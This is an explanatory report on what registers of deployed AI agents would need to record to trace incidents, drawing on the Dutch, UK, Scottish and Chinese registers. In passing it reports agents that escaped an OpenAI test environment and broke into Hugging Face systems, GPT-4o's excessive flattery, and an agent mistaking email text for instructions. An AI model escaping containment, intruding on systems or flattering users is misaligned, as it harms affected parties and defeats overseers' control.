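# What registers of deployed AI agents would need to record for incident tracing

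## What a register of AI agents is and what tracing requires

A register of AI agents, often called a registry, is a maintained list of the agents in use, with the same set of fields for each. Each agent's record in the register is its entry. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools such as a browser, an email account, a payment system or a programming environment.

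Governments have long kept registers of land, companies, cars and pesticides. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes registration as a formal requirement that a government agency know of a person, company, property or product before it may legally take part in a jurisdiction. Hadfield's argument for registering agents is mostly about courts. A lawsuit needs a defendant and an address where papers can be served. Company registers supply both, so a customer can sue a company without having to find its shareholders. No comparable register exists for AI agents, which may soon work unattended for days, signing contracts and writing to strangers.

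Hadfield notes that the United States has no register specifically for AI, while China registers algorithms and chatbots. Amsterdam, Helsinki, the Netherlands, the UK, Scotland and the EU have public registers of algorithms to inform citizens or supervise a market. Tracing, by contrast, means working back from a harmful action to the model, deployer and configuration behind it.

### Models, configurations and deployers

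A model is a large neural network that computes an output from text or other data. A model provider is the organisation that develops a model or serves it to others. A model cannot send an email on its own, so engineers surround it with code, known as scaffolding, that feeds it inputs and passes its outputs to tools. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) does not count a model alone as an agent, but scaffolding can bring it closer to being one.

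Configuration is everything besides the model that shapes what an agent does: scaffolding, tools, permissions, memory, settings and the system prompt. The system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer writes and the software gives the model at every use. Two agents on the same model can behave quite differently if their configurations differ, and a configuration change can alter an agent's behavior overnight. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) attributes this to a change in Grok's system prompt, based on xAI's own statement.

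In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) include in a full description of an agent its functions and permissions, tool versions, accessible data, code, supply-chain dependencies, memory state and the messages that agents exchange. A register could hold the more stable items, but no register could keep up with memory and messages, because they change while the agent is working.

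The deployer is the person or organisation that uses an agent under its own authority. Chan and colleagues use the word more broadly for whoever operates a system and serves it to users, which includes a company that rents out a model. The narrower sense suits tracing better because it separates the business that used an agent to deal with its customers from the business that supplied the model.

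The harm also needs a definition. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people's physical or mental health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Property includes money and an organisation's reputation. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not is a hazard.

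### An invented case

A travel company uses an agent to handle refund requests. A contractor built it on a rented model. One night the agent sends threatening messages to 400 customers.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 13 March, 18:00 | Someone changes the agent's system prompt |
| 14 March, 02:10 | The agent begins sending the threatening messages |
| 16 March | Someone updates the agent's register entry |
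| 28 April | A complaint reaches an authority |

The travel company is the deployer. If the messages caused real distress, the event is an incident under the OECD definition, because psychological harm counts as harm to health. If a filter had caught all 400 messages before they were sent, the event would have been a hazard instead. The authority starts work 45 days after the first message and finds a register entry that somebody edited after the harm.

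### Logs, databases, inventories and directories

Several other kinds of record look like a register, and some carry the name.

An activity log is the time-stamped record of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. The refund agent's log would contain the threatening messages and whatever the agent read before writing them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, recommends that logs also record intermediate outputs and handoffs between agents, so that investigators can reconstruct the sequence of events that led to a failure. A register entry contains no messages and needs to change only when the agent does, whereas a log grows with every action.

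An incident database lists events. Despite its name, *The Agent Incident Registry* by Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) is a catalogue of this kind, covering 487 agent-related events disclosed from 2022 through 2026. In 336 of these, a generative AI system acted as the agent. Of those 336, 81 involved actual harm, and many of the others are research demonstrations or disclosures of weaknesses. The OECD runs a larger database from news reports. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matters. This process will not find the refund agent if no newspaper covers it. Even good coverage would rarely include the system prompt or the agent's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues point out that current databases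 are voluntary and usually lack such sensitive material. A database gains a record because harm has occurred, whereas a register is useful for tracing only if the agent was in it beforehand.

Companies may also keep lists of their own agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) advises in-house counsel to inventory all agentic tools, credentials and network access within the organisation. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a directory for managing a company's agents and their access, serves a similar purpose. An internal inventory may well be more detailed than any public register. But the authority in the invented case cannot see it without the travel company's cooperation or a legal order, and the company's staff can alter old versions unless the company protects them.

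Some directories help agents find each other and the tools they need. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five systems, including Entra. The MCP Registry lists servers that offer tools to AI applications, and publishers submit a versioned description of each. With A2A Agent Cards, an agent's operator posts a file describing its skills and how to connect to it. These directories are closer to a phone book than to a vehicle register. One of them, the AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, does have features that would help an investigator. Its records can list the models and tools an agent depends on, and any change to a record produces a new digital fingerprint. But an agent that only emails customers doesn't need to be discovered by other agents, so there is little reason to list it there.

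### Tracing as a chain

Tracing runs through five links.

1. **An observed action.** A customer has a threatening message and the time it arrived.
2. **An identifier.** A value accompanies the agent's actions and points to a record about that agent.
3. **A register entry.** The identifier leads to exactly one entry, which an investigator can consult.
4. **The model, deployer and configuration in force at that time.** For the first message, this means the state of the agent at 02:10 on 14 March.
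5. **The logs.** They show what the agent received, produced and did.

Tracing stops at any missing link. Without the identifier, the customers may still know which company wrote to them, since its name is probably on the message, but they don't know whether an employee or an agent wrote it, or which agent if the company runs several. If the register has no entry for the agent, the identifier can't be looked up.

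The link to the configuration in force can break without anyone noticing. The entry looks complete on 28 April, but the update of 16 March may have recorded either the prompt change of 13 March, three days late, or a repaired prompt that the company put in after the messages went out. If the update overwrote the old values, an investigator cannot tell which, and may examine a configuration that was not in force when the messages were sent. The logs can go missing too. If the company deletes them after 30 days, the record of that night disappears on 13 April, about two weeks before the complaint.

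An investigator can sometimes fill a gap in the records because somebody volunteers the information. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped a test environment. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that future attacks could be harder to attribute, for instance if a malicious deployer hides its involvement. They propose an identifier that, like a licence plate, means little by itself but can be linked to a legally responsible person through a third-party register.

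*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) comes closer to covering the whole chain. It proposes a persistent identifier that is cryptographically tied to the agent's model version and configuration, listed in a register, and copied into every log entry. Without the identifier in the logs, an investigator could have the right register entry and a set of logs and still be unable to show that they concern the same agent.

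The plans now before governments cover less. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would let people register a code for software acting on their behalf. Authorities could use the code to check whom an agent is acting for. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the October draft would at first have let only individuals register, with one agent each, so the travel company could not have registered. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, objected that registration alone does not make an agent secure, and that it would also need strong authentication and a way to sign. This matters for tracing because an identifier that anyone can copy may lead to the wrong person.

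In the US Senate, bill S. 5051 would have the Federal Trade Commission register companies that provide agents to consumers for shopping and similar tasks. It would not register individual agents, and it does not seem aimed at a travel company's own refund agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Werbach that goes further. Basic registration would give each agent a unique identifier, and standard registration would add attributes including its function, responsible deployer, data permissions and degree of autonomy. Those attributes would help establish who is responsible for the refund agent, but would not show that its system prompt had changed eight hours before the first message.

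### Responsibility, cause and shared faults

"What happened with the refund agent?" is really three questions, and each needs different records.

To identify who is responsible for an agent, the authority needs the names, addresses and roles of the travel company that deployed it, the contractor that built it and the provider of the model. These facts change slowly, and a fairly simple register can hold them. The register cannot settle who is liable. Hadfield explains that a legislature might put strict liability on the user who deploys an agent or on the developer who serves the underlying model. Whichever rule applies, a claimant needs the register to provide a reliable way to find the person on whom to serve papers.

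Names do little to help establish what caused the harm. That takes the exact configuration, the logs and, ideally, a chance to run the agent again under the same conditions. The new system prompt may have caused the harm, but its timing doesn't prove it. The model provider might have altered the model the same evening, or a customer's email might have contained text that the agent mistook for an instruction. The cause can be hard to identify even with full access. After OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company tentatively suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. Pustozerova and colleagues add that the purpose of incident reporting remains undefined. Documenting an incident, reproducing it and proving it in court require different evidence.

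Chan and colleagues warn that agents built partly on the same components can have the same vulnerabilities. To find other agents that share a fault, an investigator has to start from the faulty component and look for every agent that contains it, as a carmaker with a bad batch of brakes looks for the cars that have them. Hadfield and colleagues want each agent's profile to include an "agent bill of materials" that names the underlying models and the agent's provider. This could make such a search possible if every deployer filled it in the same way.

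The case for a register seems strongest when the authority has to find other agents with the same fault. Once it has found the travel company, it can in principle get the names and logs from the company's own files, but those files do not list other companies' agents. How far the authority has to look depends on the cause. A badly worded line in the system prompt may affect only this agent, while a fault in the model could affect agents at thousands of businesses. If the fault is in the contractor's code, the authority needs to find the contractor's other clients, whose agents may have been running the same code for the six weeks before anyone complained.

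## The registers of Amsterdam, Helsinki and the Netherlands

In September 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first public registers of algorithms, on a platform by the Finnish company Saidot. In its launch notice, Amsterdam Smart City told readers they could get a quick overview of each system, look at more detail, and send feedback. The cities wanted residents to know what their governments were doing with AI. The notice does not mention incidents or investigators.

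Both registers started small. Cath and Jansen reported in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that Helsinki had five entries, mostly for chatbots in municipal services, and Amsterdam had three. One of Amsterdam's algorithms checked parked cars, another used keywords to send complaints about public spaces to the right department, and the third estimated how likely it was that someone was illegally renting a home to tourists.

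The Dutch tax office, relying on automated systems, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefits fraud, and in 2021 the government resigned over the scandal. Parliament then called for a national register, which opened in December 2022. According to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), the interior ministry involved Amsterdam from the start because the city already had experience with its own register. Since 2020 Amsterdam had also had a procedure for checking an algorithm's privacy, bias and legality, so its staff probably had answers to many of the questions on the national form. On 1 January 2025 the city merged its register into the national one, partly to save on management costs.

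An entry is a form with a lot of free text. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) lists its four parts as general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. A reader first sees a short description, the algorithm's category and status, any impact assessments, and the time of the last change. Other fields cover the data sources, human checks on the output, the appeal procedure and the provider. The register covers simple programs that follow fixed rules as well as AI.

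### Who has registered what

On 5 June 2026 the Dutch national register had 1,450 entries, up from 1,034 in July 2025, and 513 organisations had joined, according to Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). It had 675 entries at the start of 2025. The ministry hopes to reach 1,600 during 2026, which would take about as many new entries in the second half of the year as in the first. Amsterdam accounts for 69 entries. Helsinki's register had five entries in 2021, but that count is too old to show its current size.

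Public bodies classed 41 of the entries as high-risk AI systems, 653 as "impactful algorithms" and 757 as "other". So just over half the entries describe algorithms that the bodies consider neither high-risk nor impactful.

Participation varies a great deal by type of body:

| Type of body | Total | Has published | Joined, nothing published | Not joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipalities | 342 | 195 | 89 | 58 |
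| Provinces | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Environmental services | 28 | 15 | 6 | 7 |
| Safety regions | 25 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Regional health services | 25 | 2 | 1 | 22 |

Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, studied the Dutch registers through 27 interviews and 33 policy documents. According to Peljto and colleagues, more than half of municipalities had registered nothing at the time of that study. By June 2026, the share that had registered nothing had fallen to 43%.

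But the number of entries is a poor guide to how many algorithms a municipality uses. Amsterdam, Utrecht, The Hague and Rotterdam have 185 entries between them, while Maastricht and Zwolle have none. Asten, a small municipality near Eindhoven, has 13, and Eindhoven has six. This is probably because Asten has put more work into registering its algorithms, not because it uses more of them.

The dashboard doesn't break down the 1,450 algorithms by status, so it is unclear how many are still in use. Of ten Amsterdam entries on one results page of the Algorithm Register, seven were in use and three were out of use. Ten entries from one city can't represent the whole register, but they show that an entry can stay up after a body stops using the algorithm. This helps with tracing because a complaint may arrive after the system has gone. Amsterdam's own register was less dependable in its first year.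 Cath and Jansen noticed that two entries disappeared from its homepage without explanation between January and August 2021. One concerned a system for monitoring whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic. Its page was still online, but readers had to know where to find it.

It is even harder to tell how many entries are stale. All ten Amsterdam entries show a last change on 10 September 2025, between 14:28 and 15:20, so somebody apparently updated them in one batch. By the spring of 2026 they had stood unchanged for more than half a year. Perhaps the algorithms hadn't changed, or perhaps nobody had checked. Recording the date of last review could settle which. Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) observed that organisations differ in how much attention they give to keeping their register entries up to date.

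### What the entries leave out

*Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register* (Janssen, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, gives the most detailed figures on the contents of entries. Janssen examined the national register, which then had about 160 entries, and found 54.86% of fields empty. The percentages for single fields correspond to 117 entries, so Janssen may have measured a slightly earlier version. On average, only about 15% of the fields that require a particular type of value had a correct one.

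The 15% score for correctness seems to result largely from counting empty fields a second time. Janssen tested whether dates, web addresses, email addresses and algorithm types had a valid form. Only 8.55% of entries passed the test for web addresses, but 88.89% had no web address at all. If both figures refer to the same field, about ten of the 13 web addresses that organisations filled in were valid.

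A correctly formatted value can also be wrong. Janssen found an entry with "false" in the field for whether the algorithm used the national population register, next to an explanation that it did. The field for whether an algorithm was active held free text such as "active", "in use" and "working", which makes it hard to search for all algorithms in use on a given day.

For tracing, the worst gap in 2023 was the provider field, which was empty in 98.29% of entries. Only about two entries named a provider. Some public bodies will have built their own algorithms and had no provider to name, but an investigator looking for every client of one faulty supplier would have learned almost nothing from the register.

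A newer check suggests that entries now record the basic facts better. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that the Auditdienst Rijk, the government's internal audit service, examined 37 entries from ten central government organisations. The organisations had nearly always filled in the administrative fields properly, but the fields about substance mostly departed from the publication standard. The "considerations" field should weigh the case for and against an algorithm, but the auditors found almost only advantages there. The field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of entries, and outsiders could not follow a third of the entries at all.

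Nieuwenhuizen found that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. This is compatible with the much higher figure above, because the field also accepts other kinds of assessment, such as privacy checks. Of the ten Amsterdam entries, seven had nothing in this field, two listed only privacy assessments, and one listed the Dutch government's human rights assessment, the IAMA. That entry was for Smart Check, a tool that helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate.

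An investigator reading an entry today has a fair chance of learning which office to call, at least in central government, but a much smaller chance of learning how the algorithm worked or what its owner knew about the risks.

### Systems without an entry

Anyone who opens an entry can see an empty field, but finding systems that have no entry requires a count made independently of the register. The Netherlands Court of Audit made such a count for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), in which 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Only 5% of these, or about 22, were in the register.

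The government replied to questions from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that not every AI system needs an entry. The register may omit, for example, an experiment that never affected citizens or businesses, or a system whose effects are mainly indirect. This objection is reasonable, since 167 of the 433 systems were experimental, but it explains only part of the gap. Even if all 22 registered systems were among the other 266, only about 8% of those would have had an entry. The share is probably higher now, because the register has more than doubled since the start of 2025.

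No law obliges Dutch public bodies to use the register, so compliance rests on voluntary commitments. The state secretary for the interior told parliament in the Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) that a legal duty was not appropriate for the time being, and is relying instead on audits, agreed standards and the ministries' own plans. The civil society group Bits of Freedom calls for mandatory registration of high-impact algorithms in *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025).

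Dutch central government organisations agreed to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, according to a cabinet letter to the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house. Five months after that deadline, the register had 41 such entries from all levels of government. It is hard to say whether that is nearly all of the high-risk systems or a small fraction, because the government was relying on the register itself for the total. When members of the Tweede Kamer asked in the 2022–23 session how many high-risk algorithms central government used, the government answered that nobody had an overview and that the register would have to provide one.

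The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. The promise may strengthen that incentive, because if only high-risk systems carry a deadline, a lower rating also gives an organisation more time. There is no proof that any organisation has rated a system too low to avoid registration, but an investigator should be wary of treating the 41 as a complete list of systems that could do serious harm.

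Other deadlines were looser. The tax authority counted no high-risk AI systems and 84 impactful algorithms, which it planned to register in 2025 (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025). The agency that now pays out childcare benefits would follow in 2026, five years after the scandal over those benefits brought down the government. Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) had already called a complete register by 2025 unattainable, partly because public bodies expect one another to take the lead and know too little about their own algorithms.

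Bits of Freedom ran into this last problem when it sent freedom of information requests to ten large municipalities. Only Nijmegen answered within the legal limit of four weeks, and the inventories of algorithms were poor. An investigator who finds no public entry would normally turn to the organisation's internal list, but some municipalities may not have a good one.

Some omissions are deliberate. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer in the 2025–26 session, the government explained that fraudsters could use a published risk profile to adjust their behaviour. An organisation may therefore withhold such an algorithm or leave out the risk indicators, provided it can justify the exception. The Dutch competition authority describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms, its staff told Digital Government. This seems sensible for a public register, but an investigator may well need the withheld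 details.

Software from outside suppliers is perhaps the most serious gap for AI agents. Gemeente.nu reports that five of the ten organisations the Auditdienst Rijk checked had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and two of them called this a blind spot. It was also not always clear whether the developer or the user should register an algorithm.

The refund agent from the invented case would not appear in any of these registers, because the travel company is not a public body. But suppose a Dutch municipality had hired the same contractor to build an agent for parking refunds. The municipality might have no procedure for registering systems it buys, or might assume that the contractor would register the agent. If the authority then searched the register and found nothing, it still would not know whether the municipality used an agent.

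### Readers, watchdogs and civil servants

Few people seem to have read the register in its early days. The government told the Tweede Kamer in the 2022–23 session that just over 10,000 people had visited since it opened, or around 400 a week. The figures exclude separate registers such as Amsterdam's. They also don't show who the visitors were or how they used the information, and even 400 visitors a week would be enough if some were inspectors investigating a case.

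Nieuwenhuizen interviewed people at oversight authorities and watchdog groups, the readers most likely to act on an entry, and they did not find the registers useful. The Ministerie van BZK, by contrast, describes in its letter a growing role for the register among regulators and researchers, though it acknowledges that the register is mainly for citizens. The ministry gives no examples, and Nieuwenhuizen's interviews are better evidence, although they predate several hundred of today's entries.

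Cath and Jansen had doubted from the beginning that the registers would bring much accountability. They were responding to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had praised the registers for helping to make AI an ordinary public utility. They thought such praise encouraged "ethics theater", roughly a show of responsibility that avoids the hard questions. Their main evidence was what the registers left out. Amsterdam's parking entry did not cover the scanning vehicles that companies operated in the city, and its crowd-monitoring entry omitted police trials of facial recognition in the same places. Neither Amsterdam nor Helsinki listed an algorithm used in welfare or law enforcement, where errors can do the most damage, and Cath and Jansen thought it unlikely that either city ever would.

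Cath and Jansen were too pessimistic on that last point. Amsterdam has since registered Smart Check, an algorithm that offsets other income against welfare payments, and a tool that compares faces to catch people who register under a lookalike's identity. These are more contentious than the "largely uncontentious" uses that Cath and Jansen saw in 2021. Their broader charge is better supported, because Nieuwenhuizen also found that public organisations disclose selectively, and the exception for risk profiles covers the kind of algorithm that worried the two.

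Nieuwenhuizen did, however, find a benefit that an outside reader would miss. To fill in an entry, civil servants have to ask whether the algorithm is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. Registration may therefore make an organisation more careful even if nobody reads the entry. Nieuwenhuizen calls the registers "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for public organisations, but not currently a meaningful tool for transparency. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights team, similarly told Digital Government that being open about an algorithm pushes an organisation to stay critical of it.

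The two views are fairly compatible, because Cath and Jansen were writing about what the public gets from a register, while Nieuwenhuizen describes a benefit within the office that fills it in. Nieuwenhuizen calls this disciplining effect a potential one, and it doesn't apply to algorithms that nobody thinks to register. It also does more to prevent incidents than to trace them. A civil servant who thinks hard about a system's risks may stop it from doing harm, or at least leave internal documents that an investigator can later request, but the public entry can still contain no more detail than before.

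This evidence includes no case in which somebody started from a harm and used one of these registers to find the algorithm behind it. Such cases may still exist, since the researchers and auditors were mostly asking about transparency and data quality. The best-known Dutch cases don't test this use of the national register, because they came before it. In one, activists and lawyers had to take the government to court to challenge a system for detecting welfare fraud. They won, but Cath and Jansen write that even in court the government gave little information about how the system worked.

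## The registers of the UK and Scotland

Dutch public bodies register their algorithms because they have promised to. In early 2024, the UK and Scottish governments each went further by announcing that registration would become compulsory.

The UK register is a set of records on the government's website, GOV.UK. Each record is a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), filled in by a public body. The government first published the standard in November 2021 and piloted it as a voluntary scheme. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, counted fewer than ten registered tools in 2022. In February 2024 the government announced that the standard would become mandatory for central departments. A phased rollout began the following month, according to Government Digital Service's *Making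 the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI* dates the duty to 2025, probably because the duty reached different bodies at different times.

### Which tools need a record

Whether a tool needs a record depends mostly on how a public body uses it. The government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), covers tools that significantly influence a decision affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. A chatbot on a council website qualifies. Software that turns images into text probably doesn't qualify if a department uses it on an archive, but it may if the department uses it on paper application forms, because applicants could lose out if the software misreads their handwriting.

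An agent that writes to citizens about refunds would clearly be in scope. An agent that only arranges meetings and files documents for staff probably would not, because scope depends on a tool's purpose. Such an agent could still do harm outside that purpose, for example by emailing confidential files to the wrong person.

The duty covers all government departments. Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament on the government's behalf that it also covers arm's-length bodies (those that work at some distance from ministers) if they provide public services or deal directly with the public. Councils and police forces can join voluntarily.

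The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act. A department may withhold details that would help people cheat a fraud check, for example, but the guidance recommends a redacted record with a short explanation over no record. If even the tool's existence has to stay secret, the guidance recommends filling in the form and keeping it internally. This is better for tracing than having no record, because an investigator with legal powers would have a document to request.

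In each department, one named person is responsible for finding the tools that need a record. Writing a record takes about three to five hours once the information has been gathered, so most of the effort probably goes into finding the tools and getting answers from suppliers. In another ministerial answer, *Public Sector*, Murray (2025) said that suppliers have to provide enough information for the records. The guidance is less strict, advising staff to ask the supplier and to reassure a reluctant one that the form requires only a high-level description.

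### How many records, and out of how many tools

The duty produced records. The Government Digital Service raised the total from six to 59 in the 12 months to May 2025. Clark reported over 70 in July, and the total had reached 125 by April 2026. The highest count, 136 records from 73 public bodies, comes from *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an undated page by the consultancy Tesseract Academy.

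In November 2025 Murray told Parliament, in answer to a question about the register, that public bodies had published "over 36" records. Four months earlier, Clark had said over 70. Murray's statement was literally true, but the figure was probably many months old, and it seems that nobody checked the register before answering.

Even 136 is less than a tenth of the number in the voluntary Dutch register. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Dutch register also includes many municipal and minor algorithms. Still, the gap suggests that which bodies and systems a register covers can matter more than whether registration is compulsory.

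It is hard to say what share of UK government tools have a record. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, departments met their target of publishing a record by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool they had identified by March of that year. But the target left out arm's-length bodies, tools departments adopted after March, and tools they had failed to identify. Departments also drew up the list of tools themselves, so they could meet the target and still leave the register incomplete. An independent count would help, as the Court of Audit's did in the Netherlands.

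In January 2026 a Member of Parliament asked how many AI tools were in live use across central government and how the government enforced compliance with the standard. Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, replied that departments were deploying a growing number of them. When asked separately whether the science department kept, or planned to keep, a register of AI systems across government, Murray pointed to the ATRS, which leaves out most internal systems by design.

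### A duty without a penalty

A department that publishes no record of a tool faces no formal consequences. Pi and colleagues explain that it can still deploy the tool, and that compliance depends on the government's internal rules and habits. A senior official in each organisation is accountable for the accuracy of its records, but nobody outside the organisation verifies them.

In 2022, when the register was still voluntary, the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee concluded that a reliable register would need regular reviews of the entries and some form of penalty for missing or incomplete ones. The government later made the register mandatory but did not introduce a penalty.

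There is a reasonable defence of having no penalty. A fine paid by one part of government to another would mostly move public money around, and Pi and colleagues caution that a missing penalty means something different in a register of public bodies than in a register of companies. Parliament and the press can also embarrass a department that hides a tool, but only after somebody has found out about the tool, which the register was supposed to make possible.

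Stale records may be a bigger problem for tracing than missing ones, because an investigator is less likely to notice them. In 2022 Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published a record for DARAT, a tool meant to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. In it they described the data in detail, listed 46 risk factors, and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the assessment had still not appeared, and the record did not show that the police had paused the tool. Pi and colleagues learned of the pause from Amnesty International UK. An investigator who relied on the record would have thought DARAT was about to enter service.

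The duty does not cover police forces, so they broke no rule. But a department could let a record go out of date in much the same way. Departments should update a record promptly after a substantive change, though there is no fixed deadline and each organisation decides what is substantive. The examples of substantive changes include a new training dataset and a move from pilot to full use, but not a new system prompt.

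The Amnesty report is also evidence that people use these records. Pi and colleagues cite it as a case in which civil society used registration data to investigate how the government uses algorithms. Dutch watchdogs, by contrast, told Nieuwenhuizen that they did not find their registers useful. However, Amnesty was examining police algorithms in general and did not trace a particular harm back to its source.

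### The evaluation of public trust

The register's stated aims include public understanding and trust. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, BritainThinks' 2021 research for the government, found that publishing the information could raise both slightly, but described the subject as "a very low engagement topic". Participants wanted the information to be available, but expected journalists and researchers to read it on their behalf.

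In March 2026 the Government Digital Service analysed published records to evaluate how well they increase public understanding of, and trust in, the government's use of algorithms. Its short announcement gives no results beyond "insights to inform the future of public reporting", and no indication of whether any members of the public took part. This omission is serious because analysing the records could show whether they are complete and readable, but finding out whether they increase understanding or trust requires evidence from people who have read them.

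### Scotland

Scotland launched its own AI register in March 2023. Saidot, the Finnish company whose platform Amsterdam and Helsinki used, built it. The register opened with two entries, according to the Scottish AI Alliance's *PROGRAMME 8*. One was an exploratory project by the Scottish Children's Reporter Administration, which works on child protection cases, to look for signs of sexual exploitation in written records. The other was a service to help disabled people reach public services.

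Late that year FutureScot, a technology magazine, still counted two entries in the register. The same article mentioned that Marine Scotland had experimented with AI to count fish around possible wind turbine sites. Leaving this use out of the register was allowed, since registration was voluntary, but the article shows how easily a journalist could find uses that the register lacked. The register was expensive for its size. The government had paid about £237,000 for the design competition and £97,000 for the contract by the time it answered a freedom of information request in *Scottish Artificial Intelligence (AI) register, National Strategy for Economic Transformation*.

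In March 2024 the Scottish Government's *Increasing AI transparency* announced that Scotland would be the first part of the UK to require registration of any use of AI in the public sector, beginning with the government's own departments. The UK government had announced its own requirement a month earlier, but the Scottish one, as written, was much broader because it applied whether or not a system influenced decisions or interacted with the public.

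A year and a half later, in October 2025, the Scottish Government (2026) could not produce a list of its AI systems. Someone had asked which tools were in use or on trial, what they were for, and which departments used them. The government replied that the information was spread across departments, "not stored in a centralised system", and would cost more than the legal limit of £600 to collect. With a complete register, it could have answered most of the request by sending a link.

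The reply does not identify any system missing from the register, and the officials who wrote it may have forgotten that the register existed. The government did point to the register when it answered a similar request in December 2025. *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2026), which is that answer, adds that no other central register of AI systems exists. Ministers "have mandated" use of the register, and work to expand that use is "ongoing". Even if the officials only forgot about the register, an investigator who found nothing in it would have no other central register to check.

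The December answer also narrows public bodies' duty to recording AI use that "is not being centrally delivered" and systems still under development. This seems to leave out Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Disclosure Scotland, the agency that checks criminal records, told a requester in *Disclosure Scotland's use of artificial intelligence (AI) technology* that it had no AI systems in use or on trial. In the same reply, it explained that its staff have Copilot through the central government's software package and that it doesn't record which of its departments use it.

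Registering every letter that an official drafts with Copilot would be excessive. But an update that lets an office assistant send emails or change files unattended can turn it into an agent without anyone making a new decision to deploy one.

Copilot was also by far the most common AI tool among the 130 Scottish public sector staff whom FutureScot surveyed for *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026). Of the 98 who used approved tools, 94 used Copilot. About a fifth of all respondents said they used personal, unapproved AI tools for work, and the share was almost as high among those who said their organisation's rules were clear. The sample is small and may not represent the workforce, but a public body can hardly register tools that it doesn't know its staff are using.

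Coverage beyond central government is even less certain. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University found that almost a third of Scotland's 32 councils were piloting or using AI, Morning Star reported. Councils do not have to tell the government how many or what types of digital systems they use, according to the Scottish Government's *Local Authority digital systems and use of artificial intelligence queries*. The government would therefore struggle to notice if a council left its AI out of the register.

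The responsible minister wrote to a parliamentary committee in March 2026 that the register "remains mandated for the public sector" and gives the best overview of where the government uses AI internally (Lochhead, 2026). The letter does not give the number of entries. The 2023 count of two entries is too old to describe the register today, particularly because the government has since been moving old entries to a new system, according to Open Government Partnership's *Create a Public AI Register for Scotland*.

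The letter includes no deadline or penalty either. "Mandated" seems to mean that ministers have told public bodies to register and are still trying to get them to do it.

### China's compulsory filing

In China, companies whose services have "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization" cannot legally launch them without registering in the country's algorithm filing system, the Beian. The rules do not define these phrases, but Pi and colleagues write that in practice the system covers all public-facing AI services, including chatbots and image generators.

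| | UK | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Central departments and some other public bodies | Companies with public-facing AI services |
| What the public can see | Both a summary and a detailed description, in a searchable database | Brief facts about each algorithm, in Word documents |
| Deadline for reporting changes | None | Ten working days |
| Consequence of not registering | No formal one | No launch, forced removal, fines, and in extreme cases prosecution |
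| Entries in 2025 | About 80 | 5,822 |

A Chinese company must give the regulator much more information than it shows the public. The file includes the company's business licence, the identity of its legal representative, and the identity and proof of employment of the person responsible for the algorithm. It also covers data sources, the model's architecture and a security assessment, with a separate template for each of seven types of algorithm. Providers of large models must also submit their lists of blocked keywords and test questions, and go through rounds of consultation and testing with the regulator's local office.

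The public sees only the names of the algorithm, the company and the application, the algorithm's category and main purpose, and a filing number. Some app stores now require this number before they list a new app, which helps enforce the duty to register because an unregistered app may never reach its users. The number also lets investigators reliably link a product to a company, but it doesn't show which model the product was using on a given day.

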